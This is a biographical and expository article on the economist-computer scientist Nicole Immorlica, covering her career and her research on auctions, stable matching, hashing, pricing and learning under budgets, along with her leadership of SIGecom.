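# Nicole Immorlica: career and research in economics and computation

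## From MIT to Northwestern, Microsoft and Yale

Nicole Immorlica is a theoretical computer scientist who works on markets, auctions and social networks. She became a professor at Yale University in 2025 and remains a researcher at Microsoft, according to her Microsoft staff profile, *Nicole Immorlica*. Her field, economics and computation, uses computer science to study markets and incentives, and economics to study computer systems.

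Much of the field rests on mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an auction or other procedure so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 wins the painting for $80, a gain of $20, while a bid of $70 loses it. If the best rival bid is $120, the honest bidder loses, and could have won only by paying $20 more than the painting is worth to them. Mechanism designers call this auction truthful because a bidder never does better by lying.

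Market design is the applied study of how to organise real markets, including those without prices, such as the assignment of medical graduates to hospital posts and children to public schools. Designers of these markets usually look for a stable matching, a pairing of two sides in which no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

Economists worked on these problems long before computer scientists did. Immorlica counts herself among the first cohort of computer scientists to take up economics seriously. In Huizinga and Immorlica's *Ideas*, a Microsoft podcast of December 2024, she said that economists mostly looked for the optimal solution to a problem and paid little attention to how much computation or information it would take. She said computer scientists brought the habit of settling for a simpler method with an approximation guarantee, a proof that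 the method always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

### Physics, mathematics and Alvin Roth's course

In high school, Immorlica wanted to study physics, particularly cosmology. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she noticed that the day-to-day work she enjoyed was proving theorems, so she switched to computer science, which seemed to her the closest thing to mathematics that offered a promising career. According to her curriculum vitae, she earned two bachelor's degrees from MIT in June 2000, one in electrical engineering and computer science and one in mathematics, and a master's degree in computer science in December 2001.

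Her master's thesis, *Data acquisition system design for the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer experiment* (2002), was still partly in physics. Her advisor was Peter Fisher. The spectrometer is a particle detector for the International Space Station. According to NASA's *Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer (AMS)*, the project began in 1994 with the MIT physicist Samuel Ting, whose group proposed putting an antimatter detector in space.

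She went on to a doctorate because she did not feel ready for a job. On a whim, she and a group of other MIT students signed up for a Harvard course on market design, a subject they knew almost nothing about. It was taught by Alvin Roth, an economist who had redesigned the national system that matches American medical graduates to hospitals and who later won a Nobel Prize. She learned from Roth's work that an algorithm could change how people fare in a real market, and that her own skills suited this kind of work. "I like both the means and I care very deeply about the ends," she told the podcast's host, Gretchen Huizinga. Roth remained an influence, and she and her contemporaries kept meeting and talking to him at conferences.

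That recollection dates from some twenty years later, but her publications support it. In the list in *Research*, on Immorlica's website, the papers from 2003 and 2004 are about mobile phone networks, clustering, hashing and optimisation under uncertainty. Many of those from 2005 are about auctions, cost sharing and stable matching. In her dissertation of that year, she thanks Roth for discussions and proves a conjecture of his in the last main chapter.

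Immorlica also named three computer scientists as role models, more for how they ran their careers than for particular results: Jennifer Chayes, who led the Microsoft laboratory Immorlica later joined; Susan Dumais, also of Microsoft; and Éva Tardos. Another role model is the poet Walt Whitman. She read his "Song of Myself" in a poetry course for MIT alumni and was struck by the line about containing multitudes. Economic models usually give each person a single objective, called utility, to maximise, and she has suggested that economists should take more seriously the conflicting objectives that come with a person's several identities.

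### The dissertation

Immorlica wrote her doctoral dissertation, *Computing with Strategic Agents* (2005), under David Karger and Erik Demaine. It starts with an assumption computer scientists usually leave unstated, that the choice of algorithm does not affect the input. This assumption fails on an auction site such as eBay, because users supply the input and declare whatever serves them best. Immorlica asked what a designer can achieve with truthful rules in four kinds of market, and when it is better to require something weaker or stronger than truthfulness.

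The first is an auction of identical goods, say copies of a photograph, to bidders who each want one. Supply is unlimited, and the seller wants revenue. As a benchmark she took the most a seller could earn by charging everyone the same price while knowing exactly what each bidder would pay. If *u*ₖ is the *k*-th highest value, that amount is

OPT = max over *k* of (*k* × *u*ₖ).

With four bidders who value the photograph at 10, 6, 5 and 1, the best single price is 5, which sells three copies and earns 15.

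A truthful auction cannot always reach that number. Immorlica gave a proof of a result long familiar in the field, that an auction is truthful exactly when each bidder faces a price computed only from the other people's bids. If one bidder values the photograph at a thousand times what anyone else does, the other bids don't reveal it, and the auction cannot set a price that captures much of that value. Any guarantee therefore has to allow for some loss, usually a small multiple of the highest bid, *h*.

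Earlier auctions with guarantees of this kind all used random numbers. Immorlica objected that their revenue was good only with some probability and that bidders had to trust coin flips they could not check. Other researchers had already proved that a truthful auction without randomness cannot come close to the benchmark if it ignores the order of the bids, and using the order was expected not to help. With Gagan Aggarwal, Amos Fiat, Andrew Goldberg, Jason Hartline and Madhu Sudan, Immorlica showed that it does help. Their technique converts any truthful randomised auction with expected revenue *R* into a truthful auction without randomness that earns at least *R*/4 − 2*h*. Applying it to the best randomised auction then available gives OPT/13 − 2*h*.

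The general conversion takes exponential time, which is too slow for a large auction, so they also built a fast auction that earns at least OPT/4 − *h*. With a thousand bidders who each value the photograph at $1, OPT is $1,000 and the guarantee is $249. Immorlica acknowledged that randomised auctions do better, since their revenue approaches the optimum as the number of winners grows, while her guarantee stays a constant factor away. She left open whether auctions without randomness could match them.

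The same chapter deals with bidders who have a fixed budget that only they know, such as advertisers buying space on web pages. She proved with Chayes, Christian Borgs, Mohammad Mahdian and Amin Saberi that no truthful auction exists under certain technical conditions. They then dropped some of the conditions and constructed a randomised auction with good revenue. She conceded that the conditions for the impossibility result were hard to justify in practice.

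In the second market the auctioneer is the buyer, such as an internet provider that wants to send traffic across a network in which a different firm owns each link. The classic truthful rule pays every firm on the cheapest route its cost plus a bonus equal to the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost. Suppose the cheapest route has three links that cost 1 each, and a rival route costs 6. Each link lowers the total cost by 3, so each firm receives 4 and the buyer pays 12, twice the cost of the rival route. Other researchers had shown that every truthful rule can overpay badly in this way. Immorlica, working with Karger, Evdokia Nikolova and Rahul Sami, therefore gave up truthfulness and studied the rule that pays each winner its own bid. In the example, the three firms cannot ask for more than about 6 in total, or the buyer takes the other route. They proved that in a suitably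 stable state, where no group of sellers can gain more than a small amount by changing bids together, the buyer never pays significantly more than under a truthful rule and sometimes pays much less. However, the sellers must know one another's costs and settle on the same equilibrium, and Immorlica had no procedure for getting them to do so.

In the third market, residents of a town bid for electricity from a new generator, and a rule decides who gets service and how to split the bill. Immorlica looked for rules under which neither one resident nor a group could gain by lying, provided the residents do not pay one another on the side. One known way to get such a rule is to split the cost so that nobody's share rises when more people join. With Mahdian and Vahab Mirrokni, she found upper limits on the fraction of the cost that these schemes can recover for a range of problems in network and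 facility planning. She called the results "quite pessimistic" because protection against collusion often means that the rule cannot recover the full cost.

The chapter on Roth's conjecture, also written with Mahdian, is about stable matching, where no rule can make honesty everyone's best policy in every case. Immorlica and Mahdian proved that hardly anyone can gain by lying in a large random market where one side submits short preference lists. The conference version of this work won a prize in 2023.

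The dissertation ends with twelve open problems, several of them from working markets. One is how much a hospital can gain by hiding some of its vacancies. Another is why the medical match keeps finding a stable outcome when married couples apply together, even though in theory there may not be one. A third covers several questions about internet advertising, including how to rank advertisements and how to stop firms from running up competitors' bills by clicking on their advertisements.

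### Microsoft, Amsterdam and Northwestern

Immorlica continued to work on advertising in her first job, as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, from the summer of 2005 to the summer of 2007. Her papers from those years include one on pricing methods that resist click fraud and another, written with Borgs, Chayes and others, on how advertisers adjust their bids over time. She then spent a year at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam.

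In the autumn of 2008 she became an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Northwestern University, near Chicago, where she began to spend more of her time studying social networks. Microsoft gave her a New Faculty Fellowship in 2009. She also won a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for promising young faculty, for a proposal titled "Networked Game Theory and Mechanism Design". Northwestern's McCormick School of Engineering described the project as a study of how social networks form, evolve and affect behaviour. Immorlica dates the award to 2010, but the school's later notice of her Sloan fellowship implies 2011. She received the Sloan fellowship, worth $50,000, in 2012, and according to the school was one of 126 recipients that year in the United States and Canada.

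Three doctoral students graduated under her at Northwestern. Yorgos Askalidis worked with her on matching and on ratings of mobile apps, and became a data scientist at Spotify. Emmanouil Pountourakis worked with her on the cost-sharing problem, which she had studied in her dissertation, and became an assistant professor of computer science at Drexel University. Greg Stoddard co-authored work with her about the pursuit of social status and became a data scientist at The Crime Lab.

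From April to July 2011 she was a research fellow at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The Israel Institute for Advanced Studies (IIAS), on the university's campus, lists her as a fellow from Northwestern on an undated page, *Nicole Immorlica*, which probably refers to the same stay.

### Microsoft Research New England and Yale

Immorlica returned to Microsoft in the autumn of 2012, this time to its New England laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On her curriculum vitae, the Northwestern post runs until the summer of 2013, so the two jobs overlap by an academic year. A leave of absence would explain this, though she lists none. She rose to senior principal researcher and in 2021 became manager of the laboratory's economics and computation group.

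She kept teaching while in industry. Harvard gave her an award for excellence in teaching in 2018. Between 2008 and 2017, she helped design and teach week-long lecture series on market design in Tehran, Kampala, Valparaíso, L'Aquila and the Indian city of Sangli.

Immorlica received honours for 2023 in both computer science and economics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, named her a Fellow for her "contributions to economics and computation including market design, auctions, and social networks". The Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory named her an Economic Theory Fellow. Microsoft reported that the main requirement for that title is having substantially advanced economic theory, which makes it the more unusual honour for someone whose degrees are all in computing and mathematics.

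Immorlica moved to Yale in 2025. Biographies often omit the move, and the curriculum vitae on her website, which has no dated entries after 2023, still ends with Microsoft. Microsoft lists both posts and describes her research subject at the company as the design and operation of "sociotechnical systems", a term broad enough to include online platforms and social networks as well as the auctions and matching markets she studied in her dissertation.

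## Main results and the people behind them

Immorlica lists about a hundred papers on her website. Two that she wrote as a graduate student, one on stable matching and one on searching large collections of data, later won awards for lasting influence. Two from her years at Microsoft, on pricing and on learning under a budget, are part of her long collaborations with her colleagues Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins.

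### Stable matching and honesty

In *Marriage, honesty, and stability* (2005), Immorlica and Mahdian set out to explain why matching procedures that people can cheat work so well in practice. Both were then at MIT's computer science laboratory, which had issued a first version of the paper as a technical report in July 2003.

As is customary in this field, they described the problem as marrying men to women. Suppose Adam prefers Clara to Dora, and Ben prefers Dora to Clara. Clara prefers Ben to Adam, and Dora prefers Adam to Ben. Everyone would rather marry than stay single. If Adam marries Clara and Ben marries Dora, both men have their first choice and no reason to leave, so the matching is stable. Marrying Adam to Dora and Ben to Clara is also stable, because both women then have their first choice.

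The standard way to find a stable matching is a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each man proposes to his first choice. Each woman keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the others, and each rejected man proposes to his next choice. In the example, Adam proposes to Clara and Ben to Dora. Neither woman has another offer, so the procedure stops at the matching the men prefer.

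Clara can do better by leaving Adam off her list. She then rejects him, and he proposes to Dora, who rejects Ben because she prefers Adam. Ben then proposes to Clara, who gets her first choice. A man, however, can never do better by misreporting his preferences when the men propose.

Clara gains by lying because she has two stable partners, meaning men she would marry in at least one stable matching. A person with only one stable partner cannot gain by lying while everyone else is honest. So the number of people who could gain this way is at most the number with more than one stable partner.

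Roth and Elliott Peranson had found that this number was tiny in the American medical match. In 1996, only 21 of 24,749 applicants could have changed their result by lying, assuming nobody had lied already. Applicants listed about 15 programmes each in a market of some 20,000 positions. Roth and Peranson conjectured that when lists are short and random, the share of people with more than one stable partner shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

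Immorlica and Mahdian proved this and more. In their model there are *n* men and *n* women. Each man lists *k* women drawn at random, and some women may be far more popular than others. The women rank all the men, in any order whatever. As *n* grows while *k* stays fixed, the expected share of women with more than one stable husband tends to zero. Roth and Peranson's conjecture covered only the case where all women are equally popular and their rankings are random too. For equally popular women, Immorlica and Mahdian also proved that the expected number with more than one stable husband is at most

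*e*^(*k*+1) + *k*²,

however large the market. With lists of three names, that is about 64 women, whether the town has a thousand women or a million.

Their proof follows what happens when a woman turns away a husband she could have kept. He proposes to the next woman on his list, who may drop her own husband, who then proposes to someone else, and so on. The first woman gains only if this chain brings her a man she likes better. The chain stops early if a man reaches the end of his list or proposes to a single woman, who accepts him without sending anyone else away. When men's lists are short, many women get no proposals at all, so a chain will probably reach one of them before it returns to the first woman. Clara's trick would have failed if Ben had listed only Dora, because he would have given up after losing her, and Clara would have ended up alone.

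A person who expects everyone else to be honest will therefore almost always do best by being honest too. Immorlica and Mahdian also considered the more realistic case in which people know only how preferences are distributed, not what each person wants. In that case, if the women propose and the market is large enough, everyone being honest is close to an equilibrium, because nobody can expect lying to improve their result by more than a small percentage.

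The numerical bound is of little use for a market like the medical match. With lists of 15, it is about 8.9 million people, several hundred times the number who take part. The theorem gives a reason for Roth and Peranson's low count, but the bound is far too large to predict it.

People who run such markets can worry less about which stable matching to choose because, as Immorlica explained to Huizinga, most participants get the same partner in all of them. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, extended the result on honesty to markets where each participant on one side can take several partners, as schools do.

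It was still unclear whether the explanation fitted most real markets. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) pointed out in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* that Immorlica and Mahdian's proof requires preference lists so short that many people stay unmatched. Researchers had already shown that with equal numbers of men and women, and complete random lists, nearly everyone in a large market has several stable partners. Yet researchers studying real markets kept finding an almost unique stable matching.

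Ashlagi and his co-authors showed that equal numbers of men and women are the exception. Adding one woman leaves almost everyone with a single stable partner, even when the preference lists are complete, and gives the scarcer side a large advantage. With 1,000 men and 1,001 women, men marry their 7th choice on average, while the women who marry get their 145th. They compared this to a market with 100 identical sellers and 100 identical buyers, where any price between zero and the buyers' value is possible. If another seller arrives, competition drives the price to zero. The proof builds on Immorlica and Mahdian's analysis of individual chains of rejections by also tracking how the chains affect one another.

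Stable matchings can be nearly unique for other reasons. *Stable Matching* (2022) reports simulations with 2,000 people on each side, complete preference lists, and a public ranking of everyone. On average, about 50 of the 2,000 men had more than one stable partner, and most of these men were near the bottom of the ranking.

In 2023 the ACM's Special Interest Group on Economics and Computation (SIGecom) gave its Test of Time Award jointly to Immorlica and Mahdian's paper and the 2013 conference version of Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno's. According to SIGecom's *Test of Time Award*, the two papers help explain "why small cores are so common", where the core is the set of stable matchings. Roth announced the prize in his blog post *Test of Time Award 2023 to Immorlica & Mahdian, and Ashlagi, Kanoria & Leshno* (2023) and praised matching theory for "bringing theory and observation into harmony".

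### Finding similar items quickly

Immorlica's other prize-winning paper, *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Scheme Based on p-Stable Distributions* (2004), is not about economics. She wrote it with Mayur Datar of Stanford and Piotr Indyk and Vahab Mirrokni of MIT. They worked on the problem of finding the item in a large collection that is most like a given one, for example the most similar picture.

A computer can describe each picture by a long list of numbers, so each picture is a point in a space with many dimensions. Similar pictures lie close together. Comparing a new picture with every stored one is slow, and methods that divide the space into regions lose their advantage when there are many dimensions. An existing technique, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts the points into buckets so that close points tend to share a bucket. The computer then searches only the buckets that the new point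 falls into. This was simple and fast for strings of zeros and ones, but other data first needed a conversion that added time or reduced accuracy.

Datar and his co-authors found a way to assign buckets directly. The bucket number of a point *v* is

*h*(*v*) = ⌊(*a* · *v* + *b*) / *r*⌋.

Here *a* is a list of random numbers, one for each dimension. Multiplying each coordinate of *v* by its random number and adding the results gives *a* · *v*, a position on a line. The formula cuts the line into segments of length *r*, shifts the cuts by a random amount *b*, and rounds down to get the segment's number.

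Close points share a segment more often because of how the authors chose *a*. For straight-line distance, they drew its entries from the bell curve, which is a 2-stable distribution. The gap between two points on the line then also follows a bell curve, with a spread equal to the real distance between them, so points that start close together usually land close together. For other measures of distance, they used other *p*-stable distributions, which have the same kind of property.

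If *r* is 4, two points at distance 1 land in the same bucket about 80% of the time, and two points at distance 4 about 37% of the time. Combining several such formulas widens the difference. Suppose the computer builds ten tables, and two points share a bucket in a table only if five separate formulas each give them the same result. The closer pair then shares a bucket in at least one table about 98% of the time, and the more distant pair about 7% of the time.

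In the authors' tests, the method answered queries up to 40 times faster than a kd-tree, a standard index that divides up space. The tests used artificial data in which they had planted a close match, so the speedup may not carry over to real collections. However, they had also used a version of the method to search images by colour, where it was at least ten times faster than checking every image.

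The Symposium on Computational Geometry (SoCG) gave the paper a Test of Time Award in 2026. The organisers wrote in CG Week's *SoCG Test of Time Award 2026* that the committee would look mainly for long-term impact. The Computational Geometry website lists one other winner that year, a 1985 paper by Klara Kedem and Micha Sharir on moving an object past obstacles.

Razenshteyn's *High-Dimensional Similarity Search and Sketching* (2017) later presented the first algorithm to improve on locality-sensitive hashing for two common distance measures, including straight-line distance. Work on the wider problem continues, for example in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Search for ℓp Metrics* (Krauthgamer and Petruschka, 2026).

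### Simple prices for many goods

A shop selling one item to one customer has an easy pricing problem if it knows how likely the customer is to value the item at each amount. It should set the price that maximises its expected revenue, which is the price times the chance of a sale. With several items, the best selling method can be extremely complicated, even if the customer is additive, meaning that they value a set of items at the sum of the items' individual values. The seller may have to offer infinitely many lotteries, each giving the customer some chance of receiving an item in return for a given payment.

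In *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014), Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues compared this ideal with two methods any shop could use, pricing each item separately or selling everything together at one price. Of Immorlica's coauthors, Moshe Babaioff and Lucier were her colleagues at Microsoft, and Matthew Weinberg was at MIT.

Selling items separately can earn more or less than selling them as a bundle. Suppose a customer values each of two items independently at 1 or 2 with equal chance. A price of 1 always sells an item, and a price of 2 sells it half the time, so separate prices earn 2 in total on average. The two items together are worth at least 3 to the customer three quarters of the time, so a bundle price of 3 earns 2.25. If each item is instead worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, separate prices of 1 earn 0.5 per item, or 1 in total, while the best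 bundle price, also 1, earns only 0.75.

Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan had already shown that either method alone can earn a vanishingly small share of the best possible revenue as the number of items grows. Babaioff and his co-authors proved that the two methods never both fail badly. If the customer's values for the items are independent of one another, then

best possible revenue ≤ 6 × (the better of separate prices and one bundle price).

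To prove this, they let *r* be the most the seller can earn from separate prices, and divided the customer's possible values for each item into those above *r* and those below it. On average, at most one item has a value above *r*, since otherwise the seller could earn more than *r* in total by charging *r* for every item. Values above *r* are rare enough to contribute at most 2*r* to the best possible revenue.

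The lower values contribute at most their average total. If that average is no more than 4*r*, separate prices earn at least a quarter of it. If it is more, the total's standard deviation is at most about 35% of the average, so a bundle priced at two fifths of the average sells at least 65% of the time and earns more than a quarter of the average. The lower values therefore contribute at most four times what the better simple method earns, and the higher values at most twice.

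Immorlica told Huizinga that a simple menu of prices earns "almost optimal revenue". The theorem guarantees only a sixth of the optimum, but she and her coauthors knew of no case nearly that bad. In their worst example, one item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and the other 1 or 3. The best possible revenue is 2.625 and separate prices earn 2.5, a difference of 5%. They left open the exact worst-case ratio of optimal revenue to the simple menu's revenue, which lies between 1.05 and 6.

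The guarantee fails when the customer's values for different items are correlated, as they often are for related products. With many customers, neither separate prices nor a single bundle guarantees a fixed share of the best possible revenue, and dividing the goods into several bundles doesn't either.

Later researchers studied other kinds of customers. *Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity* (2015) extends simple pricing to customers who may value a set of items at less than the sum of the items' separate values. *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2026) deals with customers who want only one item.

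### Learning on a budget

A seller who doesn't know what customers will pay can learn by trying different prices, but each sale at a poor price uses up stock. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues studied such problems in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018). The "bandits" are slot machines, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing them, and the "knapsack" is a limited budget. In each round, an algorithm chooses an action, receives a reward, and uses up some of its resources. It sees only the result of the action it chose, and it must stop when a resource runs out or after *T* rounds.

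Earlier work assumed that each action's results come from the same probability distribution in every round, so past results help predict future ones. Immorlica and her co-authors dropped this assumption and allowed any sequence of rewards and costs. In this adversarial version, the algorithm has to decide how much budget to save without knowing future rewards and costs.

Suppose there are 100 rounds and a budget of 50 plays. Each play earns 1/2 in the first 50 rounds. In the last 50, either every play earns 1 or every play earns nothing. With hindsight, the best plan is to save all 50 plays for the second half if they earn 1 there, for a total of 50, and otherwise to use them all in the first half, for a total of 25.

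A player who spends two thirds of the budget early, or 33⅓ plays on average, earns 33⅓ in the good case and 16⅔ in the bad one. Each is the best possible amount for that case divided by 1.5. Spending more early lowers the earnings in the good case, and spending less early lowers them in the bad case, so no plan can guarantee a better ratio in both cases.

In longer problems, there can be a much larger gap between what an algorithm earns and what the best plan in hindsight would earn. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 10, there are cases in which every algorithm falls short of that plan by a factor of at least 100. Immorlica and her coauthors therefore used a weaker benchmark, the best fixed mix of actions, which uses the same probabilities in every round. In the good case of the example, the best mix is to play each round with probability one half, which earns 37.5 on average. A player who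 spends 40 of the 50 plays early stays within a factor of 1.25 of this benchmark in both cases.

The main theorem is that their algorithm's expected reward over *T* rounds is at least the benchmark divided by a constant multiple of log *T*, minus a loss that becomes negligible as the benchmark grows. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a ratio of benchmark to reward that grows more slowly than log *T*. The logarithm grows slowly, doubling when the number of rounds goes from 100 to 10,000.

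The algorithm makes two learning programs play a game against each other. One chooses actions, and the other chooses which resource to charge for. If the action earns *r* and uses an amount *c* of the chosen resource, the first program's score is

*r* + 1 − (*T*/*B*) × *c*,

where *B* is the budget. The second program tries to make this score low, so it learns to charge for whatever the first is using too quickly, and the first learns to economise. The idea of solving problems with two learners in a game goes back to work in the 1990s by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, one of Immorlica's co-authors on this paper. Almost any existing bandit algorithm can serve as the first program, which makes the method easy to adapt. For the adversarial version, the authors changed its settings and needed a new proof.

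A factor that grows with time is still a weak guarantee for a business with a long horizon. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) improves the factor to a constant when the budget grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins

Lucier, a theoretical computer scientist, is Immorlica's most frequent co-author. The dblp computer science bibliography lists 41 joint works up to December 2025, counting different versions of a paper once. The first, a 2010 paper with Brian Rogers from Immorlica's time at Northwestern, is about cooperation between strangers in changing social networks.

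Immorlica and Lucier's joint work centers on auctions and pricing, and Lucier has contributed mainly to the theory of mechanism design. In 2012, they and Shuchi Chawla proved that there are limits to turning an ordinary algorithm into a truthful mechanism without using details of how the algorithm works. They have also worked on more practical problems, including carbon auctions, contracts for planting forests, and an electronic marketplace for farm produce in Uganda.

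Slivkins, who was at Microsoft's New York laboratory at the time of the knapsack paper, specializes in learning from trial and error. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) cites Slivkins's introduction to bandit problems and an earlier paper on advertising budgets. The joint work with Immorlica began in November 2018, when the knapsack paper appeared along with one on getting self-interested people to try unfamiliar options by choosing which past results to show them. Immorlica lists the second paper among the five selected publications on her website, along with the matching and pricing papers.

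Immorlica and Slivkins had co-authored nine works by December 2025. Lucier co-authored six of them, all from 2023 or later, and four of those six are about generative AI.

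## Leading the Microsoft group and ACM SIGecom

Lucier and Slivkins belong to the economics and computation group that Immorlica managed at Microsoft from 2021. She had chaired SIGecom since 2019, and she held both posts for about two years.

### The group at Microsoft

According to Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computer Science (EconCS) at MSR-NE* (2017), the New England laboratory had thirty full-time researchers and postdocs, in fields as varied as computational biology, cryptography and social media. Microsoft placed economics and computer science "at the core" of the laboratory and listed four researchers under that heading: Immorlica, Lucier, and the economists Markus Mobius and Glen Weyl.

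The economists bring both theory and methods for testing predictions against data, such as predictions of how advertisers will bid under a given set of rules. According to Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* (2019), the aim of combining the two professions is markets and platforms with "robust and socially desirable properties".

The group now spans the New England and New York City laboratories. In September 2026, Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* staff list had 16 names. Besides Immorlica, Lucier, Slivkins and Mobius, the researchers were Jake Hofman, Sonia Jaffe and two people whose job title is economist, David Rothschild and Eleanor Dillon. Dillon studies how AI is changing jobs and previously led work on EconML, Microsoft's free software for estimating cause and effect with machine learning. The rest were a research manager, a postdoc, two programme managers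 and four predoctoral assistants, recent graduates who code and analyse data for two years before starting a doctorate.

Postdocs stay for one or two years and have no corporate duties. They can ask to work with data that few universities have, such as records of advertising auctions, Xbox use and the behaviour of Microsoft employees. Eleven joined between 2021 and 2024, while Immorlica was manager. Ten have since left. Nine went to universities, including MIT, Princeton, Yale and Columbia, and one went to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

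Immorlica's curriculum vitae lists only two postdocs she managed directly. Yiding Feng joined in 2021, then went to the University of Chicago before becoming an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yannai Gonczarowski, who later became an assistant professor of economics at Harvard, joined in 2019, so most of his stay must have come before she ran the group. The postdoc programme is much older. Lucier was a postdoc there in 2011, and Jacob Leshno, who shared the 2023 Test of Time Award with Immorlica, followed in 2012.

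While she was manager, several members of the group turned to generative AI. Microsoft set up an initiative, AI, Cognition, and the Economy (AICE), to study how the technology affects thinking, work and economic growth. Microsoft Research's *AI, Cognition, and the Economy (AICE)* (2024) lists nine universities that received unrestricted gifts for related research. In one pilot project, a researcher at Northeastern University and two at Microsoft planned an office assistant that would consider a worker's wellbeing as well as the time saved. In another, psychologists in London and Waterloo, Ontario, set out to study how well people judge their own ability when working with generative AI, for example when deciding whether its answer is good enough.

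AICE was broader than Immorlica's group, and she does not seem to have led it. Microsoft Research lists her on the research team with Lucier, Goldstein, Jaffe, Dillon and people from other parts of the company. Jaffe gave the opening overview at the initiative's May 2024 workshop at the New England laboratory, according to Microsoft Research's *AI, Cognition and the Economy* (2024).

Immorlica probably stopped managing the group in 2025. Huizinga still introduced her as its leader in December 2024, but the staff list of September 2026 gives her title as "Researcher". The only research manager on the list is Dan Goldstein. According to his career summary, he began managing economics and computation in New York in 2021, the year Immorlica took over in New England, so they seem to have each run half of the same group. He became partner research manager in 2025, the year she joined Yale, and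 he writes on his website that he oversees the whole area. However, his summary does not mention taking over from her, and it still places his job in New York.

### Election to SIGecom

SIGecom brings together researchers in economics and computation from universities and companies. It gives awards, supports a journal, publishes a newsletter and, above all, runs the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), the field's annual meeting. SIGecom's *Events* traces the conference back to Denver in 1999. It was called the Conference on Electronic Commerce until 2013.

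SIGecom members elect a chair, a vice-chair and a secretary-treasurer. The blog post *ACM SIGecom Elections* (2019) reported that the nominating committee had put forward Immorlica as the only candidate for chair, though members could add others by petition. Scott Duke Kominers, an economist at Harvard, beat Ariel Procaccia to become vice-chair, and Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, beat Hu Fu to become secretary-treasurer. Immorlica had written papers with both winners.

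Their term was to run from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2021. Officers can serve two more years if all of them approve, according to Lo and Taggart's *Statements from SIGecom Officers Candidates*. The three evidently served the extra two years, since ACM still listed Immorlica as chair in August 2021 and the next election was in 2023.

The officers published a *Letter from SIGecom Executive Committee* each year. In the first, Immorlica, Kominers and Ligett (2019) set themselves three goals: diversity of academic disciplines and people, a cohesive community, and "most importantly", a lasting impact on research and society. They promised to develop ways to measure their progress.

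### A larger and wider conference

The first letter reported a record attendance of about 600 at EC'19, held in Phoenix in June 2019. Attendees came from more than 30 countries, and 22% identified as female. Others watched a live stream at sites in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. Immorlica had helped choose the papers as co-chair of the programme committee, but the conference ended three days before she and her fellow officers took over, so its figures are a starting point for judging their term.

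The organisers had planned to hold EC'20 in Budapest, alongside a congress on game theory, but the pandemic forced them to move it online at short notice. Speakers recorded their talks in advance for anyone to watch, every paper had an interactive poster session, and participants met on Gather, a website that imitates moving around a room and talking to people nearby. Immorlica, Kominers and Ligett (2020) counted 1,044 registrations, 81% more than the year before. The two numbers are not really comparable, because registering for an online meeting takes far less commitment than flying to Phoenix, where EC'19 was held, but the conference clearly reached many people who would not have travelled to it.

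EC'21 was also online. It received 500 submissions and accepted 130 (Immorlica, Kominers and Ligett, 2021). To handle so many, the programme chairs appointed area chairs, who each oversaw the papers on a particular topic. The officers also announced that SIGecom's membership had grown by more than 200%, but they did not give the starting number or date. Membership cost only $10 in 2019, or $5 for students, because the leadership wanted a large membership to show the ACM that the field was strong.

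EC'22, held in Boulder, Colorado, was the first EC to combine a full in-person meeting with a full online programme. The organisers accepted 150 of 549 submissions, according to Immorlica, Kominers and Ligett (2022). The conference grew, but its acceptance rate was similar to the previous year's, at 27% compared with 26%.

The officers also tried to involve people the field had tended to leave out. In 2020, after what they called "tragic events" that year, they restated their opposition to racism and harassment and appointed the computer scientist Rediet Abebe as diversity and inclusion chair. Michal Feldman ran SafeEC, which gave members a safe way to raise ethical concerns, including complaints about harassment.

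Another programme, Global Challenges in Economics and Computation, used money from Facebook to support research on the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Ligett led it with Eric Sodomka and Katie Bernhard. Some of the lead researchers were from low- and middle-income countries. The programme led to a workshop alongside EC'20 and a mentoring scheme that Abebe and Sodomka ran.

It is hard to tell how much these efforts changed who took part, because the later letters do not update the share of women or the number of countries. The final one reports attendance from "more diverse places and academic backgrounds", without figures. The best data are on author turnover. Of the 262 people with papers at EC'20, 210 (80%) had not published at the conference the year before, up from 78% in 2019 and 72% in 2018. The officers, who called the data preliminary, found the turnover surprisingly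 large. The turnover suggests that newcomers could get in, but the count also includes regular authors who had skipped a year.

### Holding the community together

High turnover makes it harder for people in a field to get to know one another, and so did two years without meeting in person. In their last letter, the officers admitted that Covid-19 had made cohesion, especially, "more challenging than we had imagined".

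Their main response was a new online winter meeting with a single theme each year. Lucier and the economist Piotr Dworczak organised the first, in February 2021, on the auction theory of Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics. It included research talks, introductory lectures for people outside the subject, and auction games in which participants placed 103 bids for pieces of art. Hundreds of people attended. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, 90% said they would be very likely to come again, though people who enjoyed the meeting may have been more likely to answer.

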